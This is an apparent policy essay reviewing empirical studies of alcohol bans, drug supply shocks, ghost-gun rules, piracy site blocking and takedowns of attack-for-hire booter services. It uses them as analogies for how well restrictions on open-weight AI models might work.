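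Other studies disagree about total homicides. Bodenhorn's *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails* (2016) found that homicides increased after South Carolina replaced private liquor sellers with a state monopoly in 1893. Research by García-Jimeno, which Jacks and colleagues cite, found that Prohibition enforcement raised homicide by 15%. Jacks and colleagues first reported a 14.7% fall in city homicides after repeal, but the main results of their 2023 revision show no clear change. Prohibition probably left total homicide about level or raised it moderately. Even no change would be a poor result for a policy that reduced drinking, because it would mean that gang violence had offset the drop in drunken killings.

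### South Africa's five weeks without alcohol sales

Modern bans have better data. In July 2020, the South African government stopped all alcohol sales for the second time in the pandemic, to free hospital beds. Because the ban came without warning, drinkers could not stock up, and researchers could clearly compare the periods before and after it began. In *Alcohol, Violence and Injury-Induced Mortality*, Barron, Parry and colleagues (2024) estimate that the ban reduced deaths from injury by at least 14%, and also find a sharp drop in violent crime.

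A night-time curfew began at the same time and may have prevented some of these deaths. However, some people still had alcohol at home or could get it illegally, so Barron and colleagues treat 14% as a minimum for the harm that alcohol does. The total includes injuries of every kind, so it would reflect any increase caused by people turning to other drugs. But the ban lasted only five weeks, too short to show what smugglers might have organised in a year.

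### Bihar's ban

The Indian state of Bihar has had a much longer and stricter ban since April 2016, which prohibits drinking alcohol as well as making and selling it. *Effects of a large-scale alcohol ban on population-level alcohol intake* (Chakrabarti, Christopher and colleagues, 2024) uses India's National Family Health Survey to compare Bihar with its neighbours before and after the ban.

The shares of people who drank frequently appear in News Arena's *Bihar alcohol ban cuts partner violence by 21L* (2024):

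| | Earlier survey | Just before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar | 9.7% | 15% | 7.8% |
| Neighbouring states | 7.2% | 10.3% | 10.4% |

After Bihar banned alcohol, frequent drinking fell by 7.2 percentage points there and rose by 0.1 points in the neighbouring states. A simple difference-in-differences therefore gives a reduction of 7.3 points, about half the level before the ban. Drinking had been rising faster in Bihar than in the neighbouring states, so the true effect could be larger if that trend would have continued without the ban.

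The survey asked people about something that had become a crime, so some drinkers surely denied it. Household spending on alcohol, which also fell as soon as the ban began, has the same problem. Violence at home is a more useful check, because the ban gave women no legal reason to hide a husband's violence. The study estimates that the ban prevented 2.1 million cases of partner violence, according to Business Standard's *Bihar alcohol ban prevented 2.1 mn cases of partner violence*.

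Two further studies support the link. Gulaty, in *The Impact of Closed Bars Behind Closed Doors*, compared places within Bihar and found that physical violence by partners rose less after the ban where drinking had been more common. In Kerala, another Indian state, a partial ban reduced drinking in bars, and partner violence fell too. Basu, Byambasuren and Chau (2025), in *Alcohol Consumption and Intimate Partner Violence*, report that both returned to their old levels after the state lifted the ban. A general change in attitudes would not easily explain both the fall and the rebound.

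Bihar has also had mass poisonings from illicit liquor. One in December 2022 killed dozens of people in and around Saran district. The study's estimates don't include these deaths because its latest survey was done before then. Official counts of such deaths are probably too low, because families have a reason to hide the cause when drinking is a crime.

### Evasion takes time to organise

Bans seem to reduce drinking most at the start, before illegal suppliers have built up their business. In the United States, drinking first fell by about 70%, but within several years it was only 30–40% below its level before the ban. The illegal trade was still growing late in the decade, with Canadian whisky exports to the United States rising from 665,000 gallons in 1925 to 1.2 million in 1928, according to figures Owens cites. The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from one country, though, and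 Bihar is a partial exception to it, since reported drinking there was still down by half more than three years into the ban.

Alcohol bans worked best early on, when illegal sellers still had to acquire stills, trucks and customers. Copying a model file requires none of these, so a ban on a model that is already public might never have a similar early period.

The first claim in the argument against restrictions, that people get the banned good anyway, was therefore true of most American drinking by the late 1920s. But the rest of the drinking had stopped, and the evidence from infant deaths, injuries and domestic violence suggests that some of the harm stopped with it. Most of that harm came from people who had not planned it. A man who hits his wife when drunk, for example, is a casual misuser in the sense used here. These results provide little evidence about people who plan an attack.

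The claim about substitution is mostly untested, since few of these studies examined whether drinkers turned to other drugs. The claim about lawful users is plainly right, because moderate drinkers either gave up alcohol or paid more for riskier alcohol, and taxpayers had to replace the alcohol taxes that had supplied about 15% of all government revenue. The death counts don't include these losses.

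## What happens when a drug's supply is cut?

Heroin and methamphetamine have been illegal for so long that no good data exist from before their bans, so researchers study supply shocks, which are sudden shortages in a market that otherwise carries on. A shock can follow a police operation, a rule on precursors (the chemicals that go into a drug) or a change to a legal pill. Because a shock is sudden, its effect on prices, hospital admissions and deaths is easier to separate from slow trends. Researchers can also see how fast suppliers recover in the following months.

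### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In the 1990s most American methamphetamine makers needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, the decongestants in many cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that turning these chemicals into methamphetamine is fairly simple, but producing them takes a large industrial plant. Their production was therefore a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few actors that a rule can reach nearly all of them.

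In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers that were diverting these chemicals to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%.

Few users seem to have switched to another drug. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed research on precursor controls in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* They report that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, and that admissions for alcohol rose slightly.

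But suppliers recovered quickly. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially even while methamphetamine was scarce.

It is unclear which action caused the shortage. In their review, Giommoni and colleagues attribute a 50% fall in Californian hospital admissions to the closure of a company that diverted chemicals, and a 48% fall to a federal law that tightened controls on precursors in the same year. Two sets of researchers probably measured the same shortage and attributed it to different causes, so the review may count one success twice.

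### Cold medicine and the move to Mexico

Later American rules mostly restricted shop sales. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine containing these decongestants a person could buy. Most also required buyers to show identification, and many required shops to keep a log of buyers. Dobkin and colleagues used the laws' different starting dates to estimate their effects in a difference-in-differences analysis. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Yet the price did not rise, and workplace and hospital drug tests showed no change in use.

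The likely reason is that Mexican methamphetamine replaced the lost supply. Freylejer and Orr, as summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated that the controls at least doubled US production costs. In the areas farthest from the Mexican border, imports rose from about 40% of the market to 60–75%. Without those imports, the controls would have raised prices roughly three to six times as much as they did.

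The laws still helped by reducing the number of home laboratories, which are dangerous and leave toxic waste. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that laboratory incidents rose again in some places after people changed how they bought the medicine and made the drug.

Mexico then tightened its own rules. After Mexican authorities closed a company that was diverting precursors in 2007, treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Mexican producers responded by switching to a recipe that needs no pseudoephedrine. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes how cheap and highly potent Mexican methamphetamine spread across North America, especially after 2015, and displaced the American product. Twenty years of controls had changed who made the drug and how, but the shortages they caused were temporary.

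### The OxyContin pill that resisted crushing

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that slowly releases an opioid, oxycodone. People who misused the original pill often crushed it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. Patients could still get the drug, but it was much less appealing to people who wanted the whole dose at once.

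Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the months when trends in opioid consumption and heroin deaths changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Heroin deaths climbed fastest in areas where people already had more access to both heroin and opioids. Evans and colleagues found one additional heroin death for each prescription opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented.

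Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula reached a similar result in 2018 by comparing states. States with more OxyContin misuse before the change had a larger fall in misuse and a steeper rise in heroin deaths afterwards. They estimate that the new pill accounts for most or all of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The main alternative explanation is that heroin dealers were already expanding in those states for other reasons, but that would not easily explain why the trend changed within a month.

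If harm is measured in deaths, s·h was therefore about 1. Many people who gave up OxyContin surely did not turn to heroin, so heroin must have been much more dangerous than OxyContin for those who did. If a third of those who gave up OxyContin switched, each switcher's risk of death would have had to triple to cancel the benefit. Deaths are also only part of the harm, since people who inject heroin can catch hepatitis C and other infections.

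Two later developments could change this conclusion in opposite directions. The new pill may have kept some people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would take years to appear. But fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, began to enter the heroin supply in 2012 or 2013, so people who had moved from pills to heroin were soon in far greater danger.

Researchers have paid much less attention to pain patients. Those who swallowed the pill whole got the same dose as before, although some found the new version harder to swallow. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration refused on safety grounds to allow generic copies of the old pill, and this protected Purdue from cheaper competitors. These burdens seem modest compared with losing a prescription, but no good estimate of their total exists.

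### Australia's heroin shortage

Heroin suddenly became scarce across Australia in January 2001. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"*, by Degenhardt, Day and colleagues (2006), reports that opioid deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001, then stayed at about that level for three years. The comparison may exaggerate the effect somewhat because it starts from the peak year. Still, few drug policies have been followed by such a large fall in deaths.

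Some people who injected drugs switched to cocaine in New South Wales, and to amphetamines and sedatives in Victoria. *Was an increase in cocaine use among injecting drug users* reports that police incidents for cocaine possession in New South Wales were up 207% after two months, but returned to their earlier level within the following year or so. Violent property crime also rose briefly there. Degenhardt and colleagues found no early increase in deaths from the other drugs. They found a small later increase in deaths from stimulants, but it was far smaller than the number of lives saved.

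Dietze and Fitzgerald did not dispute that heroin supply fell sharply, but they argued that the late 1990s had been a glut, so the "shortage" may have been a return to normal. Degenhardt and colleagues tested this idea with 17 monthly or quarterly indicators from New South Wales. The break in January 2001 explained about six times as much of the variation in these indicators as the glut did. The dispute is more about what to call the change than about policy, because deaths fell when heroin became scarce, whether or not its earlier abundance was normal.

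The cause of the shortage is harder to establish. After interviewing dozens of officials and other informants, Degenhardt and colleagues concluded that several causes had combined, one of which was probably a series of police operations against the few networks that brought in large shipments. In 2000 the authorities seized over 1,000 kilograms, about 30% of a year's consumption, and arrested key organisers. Earlier studies that found no effect from routine seizures had examined seizures of a smaller share, about 10%. Dobkin and colleagues instead attribute the shortage to the Taliban's suppression of opium poppies in Afghanistan. That explanation fits poorly, because Australia's heroin came mainly from South East Asia, and other countries supplied from that region had no shortage until at least a year later.

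Couriers carrying small amounts later replaced some of the large shipments, but they did not restore the old supply, at least in the years for which the researchers had data. Treatment was also widely available to Australians who could no longer find heroin, which probably kept some of them from using more dangerous substitutes.

### China's ban on fentanyl

Until 2019, much of the fentanyl in the United States came directly from China. Whenever the Chinese government banned one version, chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result lawfully. In May 2019 China closed this loophole by controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a single class.

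Shipments of finished fentanyl from China largely stopped, but Chinese firms sold precursors to Mexican trafficking groups, which made the drug themselves. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) describes the ban as an opening for Mexican production. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to 76,000 in 2023.

The ban may not have caused this rise. The pandemic began soon afterwards, and by one estimate that Dasgupta cites, the pandemic and its restrictions accounted for up to 49% of the increase in overdose deaths in 2020. Fentanyl was also still spreading westwards across the country. But the ban failed to make the drug scarce. It covered only the finished product, so Chinese firms could keep their customers by selling them the chemicals used to make it.

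### Why American overdose deaths fell after 2023

Midgette and Reuter (2024) observed that American drug deaths had doubled about every eight years for four decades, almost regardless of the policy in force or the drug in use. At that rate, there would have been about 115,000 deaths in 2024. Instead, deaths fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, according to *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, a report by Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026) for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Deaths have kept falling, and Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, puts them at nearly 68,000 in the year to March 2026.

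In January 2026, Vangelov and colleagues proposed an explanation in the journal *Science* under the title *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* They suggested that something had disrupted the fentanyl trade from mid-2023, possibly action by the Chinese government against precursors. The evidence comes from several unrelated sources:

- The purity of fentanyl powder seized by US authorities fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024.
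- On a Reddit forum about fentanyl, the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads before July 2023 and in 143 of 3,993 afterwards, as Vangelov and Reuter reported in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*
- Deaths also fell in Canada, which has very different drug policies but a similar fentanyl supply.
- The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) saw signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to get some precursors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

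Peter Reuter, who co-wrote the paper, told EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, that demand had probably not fallen, because prices had not. That inference is weak by itself, because the price can stay the same if supply and demand both shrink, and dealers in a shortage often dilute the drug instead of charging more.

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, a reanalysis by Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), challenges the national explanation. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the measured purity of fentanyl powder doubled, but the fentanyl death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose only in the West. Two series that both rise and then fall will also look related whatever their causes. Dasgupta and colleagues found, for example, that deaths tracked inflation and consumer confidence more closely than they tracked purity, although neither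 has any direct link to overdoses.

The apparent peak and decline in purity may also partly reflect which samples the DEA's laboratories tested. In 2023 the DEA told them to focus on seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what users buy.

This weakens the purity evidence more than the supply explanation. If the purity figures are unreliable, the fact that deaths fell while measured purity rose doesn't disprove a shortage either. The reanalysis had only 12 to 15 months of data for each period and looked only at month-to-month changes, so it could easily miss a gradual effect. In the year from October 2023, fentanyl deaths fell by between 44% and 49% in all four regions of the country. A shock to a shared supply would be more likely to produce such a uniform fall than local programmes that started at different times.

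Other causes clearly contributed, since deaths in some states had peaked as early as 2020 or 2021. Communities distributed more naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and widened access to treatment. There may also be fewer people at risk, because many of the most vulnerable users had already died. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of people with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and a model published in 2022 that predicted a peak in 2023.

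Events in the West favour the supply explanation. Tanz and colleagues measured fentanyl in the urine of patients in addiction treatment. In the West, its concentration fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268%, to about 50% above its starting level. Overdose deaths in several western states also began to rise in late 2024, despite naloxone and treatment. In the other three regions, concentrations fell by 34% to 65% over the whole period. The patients may not represent all users, and lower concentrations can also mean that people are using less.

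So a shortage probably accounts for part of the national fall in deaths, most plausibly the steep drop in 2024. Whether the Chinese government caused the shortage is much less clear. China's formal controls on three more precursors took effect only in September 2024, more than a year after deaths began to fall, although officials could have put pressure on suppliers earlier. Mann (2026), in *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims*, notes that the White House attributed the fall to its own successes, although most of the progress came under the previous administration.

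### Does prohibition make drugs stronger?

In 1986 Richard Cowan, an advocate of legalizing drugs, coined the phrase "iron law of prohibition" for the idea that tougher enforcement makes drugs more potent. The argument is that smuggling adds less to the cost of each dose when the drug is stronger. If smuggling adds $30 to the cost of a gram of any drug, a weak drug with 10 doses per gram costs $3 more per dose, while a strong one with 300 doses per gram costs 10 cents more. Stronger drugs are also easier to hide, so smugglers should prefer them, as bootleggers preferred spirits to beer.

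Fentanyl fits this pattern well. It is many times stronger than heroin, so a parcel can supply a city, and Midgette and Reuter describe it as a cheaper and more potent replacement for heroin. The return of more potent powder in the western states, where counterfeit pills had been common, also fits the pattern.

The supply shocks mostly contradict the idea that enforcement reliably makes drugs stronger. Purity fell from 90% to 20% in the methamphetamine shortage and dropped sharply in Australia too, because dealers with too little to sell diluted what they had. *Organised crime and the efforts to combat it* describes a "prohibition ratchet" in which purity falls with each shortage and never recovers, but methamphetamine purity was close to its old level within 18 months.

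These results cover different time spans. In the short run, a shortage weakens the drug on sale, but over many years smuggling costs give traffickers a reason to switch to a stronger drug. Even the long-run effect is only a tendency. Chemists first made fentanyl around 1960, but it did not take over the American market until the 2010s, and heroin remained the main illegal opioid in most of Europe under similar bans. Legal cannabis has also become much stronger, even though its sellers don't need to smuggle it.

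The tendency still matters, because it can raise h or g in the formula long after a restriction begins. A study that ends after two years would measure the benefit of scarcer heroin but miss the arrival of fentanyl.

### When enforcement costs more than it saves

Cutting a drug's supply can increase the total value of the trade in it. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman based an argument against drug enforcement on this point in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006). Suppose users buy 100 grams of a drug a week at $100 a gram, and enforcement doubles the price. If demand is inelastic, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, users might still buy 70 grams. They would then spend $14,000 a week instead of $10,000.

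In a competitive market, that money covers the sellers' costs, such as bribes, lost shipments and pay for people who risk prison. The extra $4,000 is therefore mostly wasted, on top of what the government spends on police and prisons. A tax of $100 a gram on a legal drug would cut purchases by the same 30 grams, but the state would collect $7,000. Becker and colleagues concluded that with inelastic demand, enforcement is worthwhile only if the drug's use has a negative value to society, even after counting what users gain from it.

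The methamphetamine shortage roughly fits their assumption that demand is inelastic. The price tripled while hospital admissions halved, so if purchases also halved, users spent 50% more. In Australia, Degenhardt and colleagues thought that both heroin use and spending on it fell, which would make demand elastic and reverse the argument. Neither country recorded the quantities sold, so both conclusions are uncertain.

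Some users may steal more if they have to spend more on drugs. A study by d'Este, included in Giommoni and colleagues' review, found that thefts and burglaries rose by 3–4% after American states restricted cold medicine. But Dobkin and colleagues found no increase in the price of methamphetamine after the same laws, so it isn't obvious why users would have needed more money.

The argument also leaves out deaths unless someone assigns them a monetary value. A policy could enrich traffickers and still be worthwhile if it prevented several hundred fatal overdoses a year. A free file such as an open-weight model has no seller whose income would rise this way, unless a restriction created a paid black market.

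### Why some shortages last

| Supply cut | Source of supply | What replaced it | How long use or deaths stayed lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| US methamphetamine, 1995 | Few bulk suppliers of precursors | Other precursor sources | About 18 months |
| US cold medicine, 2004–06 | Many small laboratories | Mexican imports | No measurable fall in use |
| OxyContin, 2010 | One company | Heroin | No fall in total opioid deaths |
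| Australian heroin, 2001 | Few large smuggling networks | Couriers; other drugs | At least three years |
| US fentanyl, since 2023 | Mexican groups using Chinese chemicals | Still uncertain | Over two years nationally, less in parts of the West |

Controls on the chemicals used to make drugs work more often when there are few suppliers to control. In Giommoni and colleagues' review, both closures of companies that diverted chemicals had an effect, as did five of ten rules on wholesale trade but only seven of 25 rules on retail sales. Having an effect here means that a study found some significant improvement, not that total harm fell, and several of these successes overlap. The pattern still makes sense, because raiding one wholesaler can stop more chemicals than making thousands of pharmacies keep logbooks.

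However, having few suppliers does not guarantee that a restriction's effect will last. OxyContin's only maker changed every new pill, but users could turn to heroin, which was already on sale. The methamphetamine suppliers of 1995 were also few, but their customers found other sources within months.

Supply recovers faster when a drug can be made in many ways. Heroin producers need to grow poppies, harvest them and move the drug a long way to market, while a chemist who cannot get one precursor for a synthetic drug can often start from another. But the review describes one restriction on a chemical whose effects lasted surprisingly long. In 2006, the United States restricted sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers use. The price of cocaine then doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past month fell by 29%, with little recovery over five to eight years. Colombia and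 Mexico were also fighting the cocaine trade in those years, so the restriction may not explain all of the change.

Dependent users have a reason to keep looking for drugs, but the harm depends on what they find. Many users in both Australia and the United States were dependent on opioids. The Australians who switched mostly moved to stimulants and sedatives or entered treatment, while many Americans who lost OxyContin turned to another opioid, whose strength was unpredictable.

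Even a short interruption can be valuable, because a death that a shortage prevents is not simply postponed until supply recovers. But the rule usually outlasts its benefit. In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2024) judge that the early controls were probably worthwhile, but that producers' later adjustments weakened the case for them. Americans with a cold still have to show identification to buy pseudoephedrine, two decades after Mexican suppliers replaced the output of the laboratories that the rule closed.

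## Can a thing that spreads as a file be restricted?

Drug shortages happen because somebody has to make and deliver every dose. Anyone with a copy of a gun plan, a pirated film or a model's weights can make more copies, and criminals can rebuild an illegal website from a copy almost as easily. Governments and companies have tried to restrict all of these, and in several cases researchers measured what users did next.

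### Gun plans that nobody could recall

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas firm run by a law student named Cody Wilson, published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The US State Department soon used its arms export rules to order the firm to take the plans down. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, and file-sharing sites still carry them.

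Wilson sued in 2015. The Justice Department settled in 2018 and allowed the firm to publish the files, but a federal judge declared the settlement illegal a year later, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun maker. The Third Circuit rejected the firm's challenge to that law in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges accepted that computer code can be protected speech but found that the firm had not shown its own code to be expressive enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August the firm asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

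None of this made the plans hard to find, yet for years few criminals seem to have used them. *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by ATF, the federal agency that regulates guns, notes that the first home-made guns police found at crime scenes were typically pistols built from kits, and that printed ones have become more common only recently. A single kit maker, Polymer80, produced more than 88% of the identifiable home-made guns that police recovered at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021, according to The Trace (2024). Its share of all recovered home-made guns is probably lower, because a printed gun has no manufacturer to identify. Still, most people who wanted an untraceable gun apparently paid for a kit even though the plans for a printed one were free. Many kits took under half an hour to assemble and needed no special skill.

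### Kits have sellers

Until August 2022 federal law did not treat an unfinished kit as a gun, so anyone could order one without a background check. A new ATF rule then required sellers of kits that buyers can readily turn into working guns to get a licence, run background checks, record each sale and put serial numbers on the parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) reports that seven of the nine justices upheld the rule in March 2025. Kits that take more expertise or special tools may still fall outside it, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

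A kit seller has an address and a bank account and must ship a parcel to every customer, so officials can inspect the business and cities can sue it. Polymer80 closed in 2024 because of lawsuits and the new rule. Someone who posts a file needs to do it only once, perhaps anonymously, and others can then keep copying it without his help.

The table shows how many home-made guns police recovered in the year the rule took effect and in the year after. The national figures come from ATF and the city figures from The Trace.

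| Place | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, without conversion devices | 24,308 | 21,674 | −11% |
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 | −9% |
| Washington, D.C. | 500 | 407 | −19% |
| New York City | 436 | 400 | −8% |
| Oakland | 354 | 305 | −14% |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 | −13% |

The first row leaves out conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. ATF's published total includes them and rose slightly, from 27,232 to 27,490, while recoveries of the devices almost doubled.

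These numbers are rough. Police were getting better at recognising home-made guns, which would hide part of any fall. But three of the cities in the table had urged the Supreme Court to uphold the rule, so they may not be typical. The Chicago Tribune's *CPD recovering a steady number of ghost guns* (2025) found that Chicago police kept recovering about 400 home-made guns a year despite a 2022 state law.

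California offers a better comparison. By 2023 police there were recovering over 23% fewer home-made guns than in 2021, while recoveries of ordinary guns had stayed roughly level since 2019. A general decline in crime or in police activity should have lowered both. If people who could no longer get a kit had bought an ordinary gun on the street instead, recoveries of ordinary guns should have risen. But California passed strict laws of its own in 2022, so the decline can't all be attributed to the federal rule. ATF's count for California also averaged 10,562 a year in 2022 and 2023, which is too high to match the decline the state reported.

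### Some users moved to printed guns

The campaign group Everytown (2025) collected data from American cities and found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. In 20 large cities, recoveries of printed guns rose by nearly 1,000% in five years. The rise may reflect displacement, but its scale is unclear because Everytown's summary gives no counts, and a large percentage increase can come from a small base. For example, if recoveries in one city rose from 5 to 55 for printed guns and fell from 400 to 230 for Polymer80 guns, the printed guns would offset only 29% of the fall.

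New York's count of seized ghost guns includes both kit-built and printed guns. It fell from 436 in 2022 to 293 in 2025 even though police were finding more printed guns, so printing had replaced only part of what the kits used to supply. The decline may be reversing, though. Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, reports 199 seizures by 10 August 2026, up from 168 at the same point in 2025 but well below the 304 of 2024.

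Averages matter less for a planned killing. In December 2024 a 26-year-old allegedly used a printed gun to shoot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan. Prompted by the case, The Trace (2025) examined whether Polymer80's closure had shrunk the market or scattered it, and the officials and researchers it interviewed called the gains tenuous. A person with a printer can also become a supplier. ATF describes a convicted felon in Wisconsin, already barred by federal law from having a gun, who printed guns in a basement and traded them for methamphetamine.

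Lawful makers have lost fairly little, because the kit rule doesn't stop anyone who may own a gun from building one. Building guns at home is also more common than the crime figures suggest. *Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) estimates from a national survey that 2.9 million adults own about 10 million home-made guns, of which 34% came from kits and 16% from printers. Among owners who got their latest home-made gun within the previous two years, 67% had gone through a background check, compared with 45% of the others. Only 40 people in the sample had got one that recently, so the gap is suggestive at best.

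Kit sales collapsed after the rule, and David Pucino of Giffords, a gun-control group, argues that this would not have happened if hobbyists had been the real customers. The collapse doesn't prove his point, since some hobbyists also dislike serial numbers and sales records, and lawsuits were driving sellers out at the same time. But buyers who chose kits mainly because they required no background check no longer had that reason.

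The rule's future is uncertain because in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held important parts of it unconstitutional, a question the Supreme Court had not considered. TechSpot reports that the judge barred ATF from enforcing those parts against Defense Distributed or any current or future member of the Second Amendment Foundation. Meanwhile, officials are turning from the files to the printers. Manhattan's district attorney has asked a Chinese manufacturer to install software that stops its printers from making gun parts, and California's Assembly has passed a bill to require such software. Unlike a file, a printer has a manufacturer that can be asked to add these controls, but it is unclear how well they could work.

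### Blocking one pirate site, then many

Piracy gives a better view of what users do, because researchers can follow the same people from site to site. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 piracy sites in late 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), by Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and colleagues, studied all three rounds. It used individual browsing records to compare people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If blocking had an effect, the frequent visitors' behaviour should have changed more.

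Blocking only The Pirate Bay achieved little. Its users switched to other piracy sites or to copies of The Pirate Bay at new addresses, or they used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be elsewhere. Their use of legal services did not increase.

The larger rounds had a different result. In *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), an earlier paper on the 53 sites, Danaher, Smith and Rahul Telang found that visits to those sites fell by 90%, with no increase in visits to unblocked piracy sites. Among the people affected, total piracy fell by 22%, visits to paid streaming services rose by 6%, and the number of videos watched on free, legal, ad-supported services rose by 10%.

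The figures of 90% and 22% imply that the blocked sites had supplied only about a quarter of these people's piracy. The rest continued elsewhere. The blocks didn't make films unavailable, since anyone willing to search could still find a pirated copy. They reduced piracy only because many people didn't bother. Most users probably know a handful of sites. If one is blocked, they can go to the next, but if most are blocked at once, they have to search for a new one when they could easily watch Netflix instead.

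The film industry, which has an interest in these results, has helped fund the research centre at Carnegie Mellon University where Smith and Telang work. Other researchers found less effect in Germany, where police shut down kino.to, the country's leading site for pirated video, in June 2011. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert compared German users with users in unaffected countries in *Catch Me If You Can* (2018). Piracy dipped only briefly and legal viewing hardly rose, because users soon found other sites. The market also split among many smaller sites, which would make the next shutdown harder. These results are consistent with the British findings, because kino.to was one site, like The Pirate Bay, and Germans in 2011 had fewer attractive legal services to turn to.

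Shutting down a large enough site can raise lawful sales. After US authorities closed Megaupload, a huge file-hosting service, in January 2012, major studios' revenue from digital films rose by 6.5–8.5%, according to Danaher and Smith's *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014). But the shutdown may also have hurt some of the lawful sellers it was meant to help. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer found in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (2017) that smaller films seem to have earned less in cinemas afterwards. They suggest that pirates who liked an obscure film used to recommend it to people who then paid to see it.

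### Hiding the links

Removing a search result is an even weaker measure than blocking a site, because anyone who has the address can still open the file. Imke Reimers tested this kind of measure in *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (2016). A publisher had hired a company to look for unauthorised copies of its books and ask websites and search engines to remove the links. Protection began at different times for different titles, so Reimers could compare protected books with those not yet protected. Sales of protected e-books rose by at least 14%. Sales of printed books did not clearly change, as expected if pirated files mainly compete with legal files.

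*Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (Liron Sivan, Smith and Telang, 2014) used an experiment to isolate the effect of search results. Participants looked for a film with a search engine that the researchers had secretly altered to show some people more pirate links near the top and others more legal ones. People who saw mostly legal links were more likely to get the film legally, even though the pirated copies were still online.

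The e-book result shows how much a few minutes of extra effort can matter to someone only mildly interested in the free copy. The result also depends on the next option. A reader who gives up on piracy can buy the same book, which does no harm, so h in the formula is zero. For a would-be misuser of an open model, h depends largely on whether a hosted model would answer the same request.

### Police against attack-for-hire sites

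A "booter" service charges a few tens of dollars a month to flood a chosen website or home connection with enough traffic to knock it offline. Many customers are young men who want to knock a rival out of an online game. Booters need servers as well as software, so they are not pure files. But an operator with a backup can reopen under a new web address within hours, so booters are a good test of how quickly a seized digital good comes back.

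Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas and colleagues measured police action against booters in *Booting the Booters* (2019). They used five years of records of attacks and of the usage figures that booters publish about themselves, and looked for weeks when attacks fell below the expected number. Court cases in the news had no consistent effect. Taking down a single booter led to a significant fall, but a short one. Broader measures lasted longer:

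- After HackForums, a popular hacking forum, closed its market for booters in 2016, attacks fell for 13 weeks.
- After the FBI seized many booters at once and charged several operators in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

The researchers also examined an unusually cheap measure, the search advertisements that Britain's National Crime Agency bought from late 2017 to mid-2018 to tell people looking for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing in those months while attacks on American ones kept rising. The comparison covers only two countries, so something else could explain the gap. If the advertisements worked, they can only have deterred people who were not very committed, and many of the customers were teenagers.

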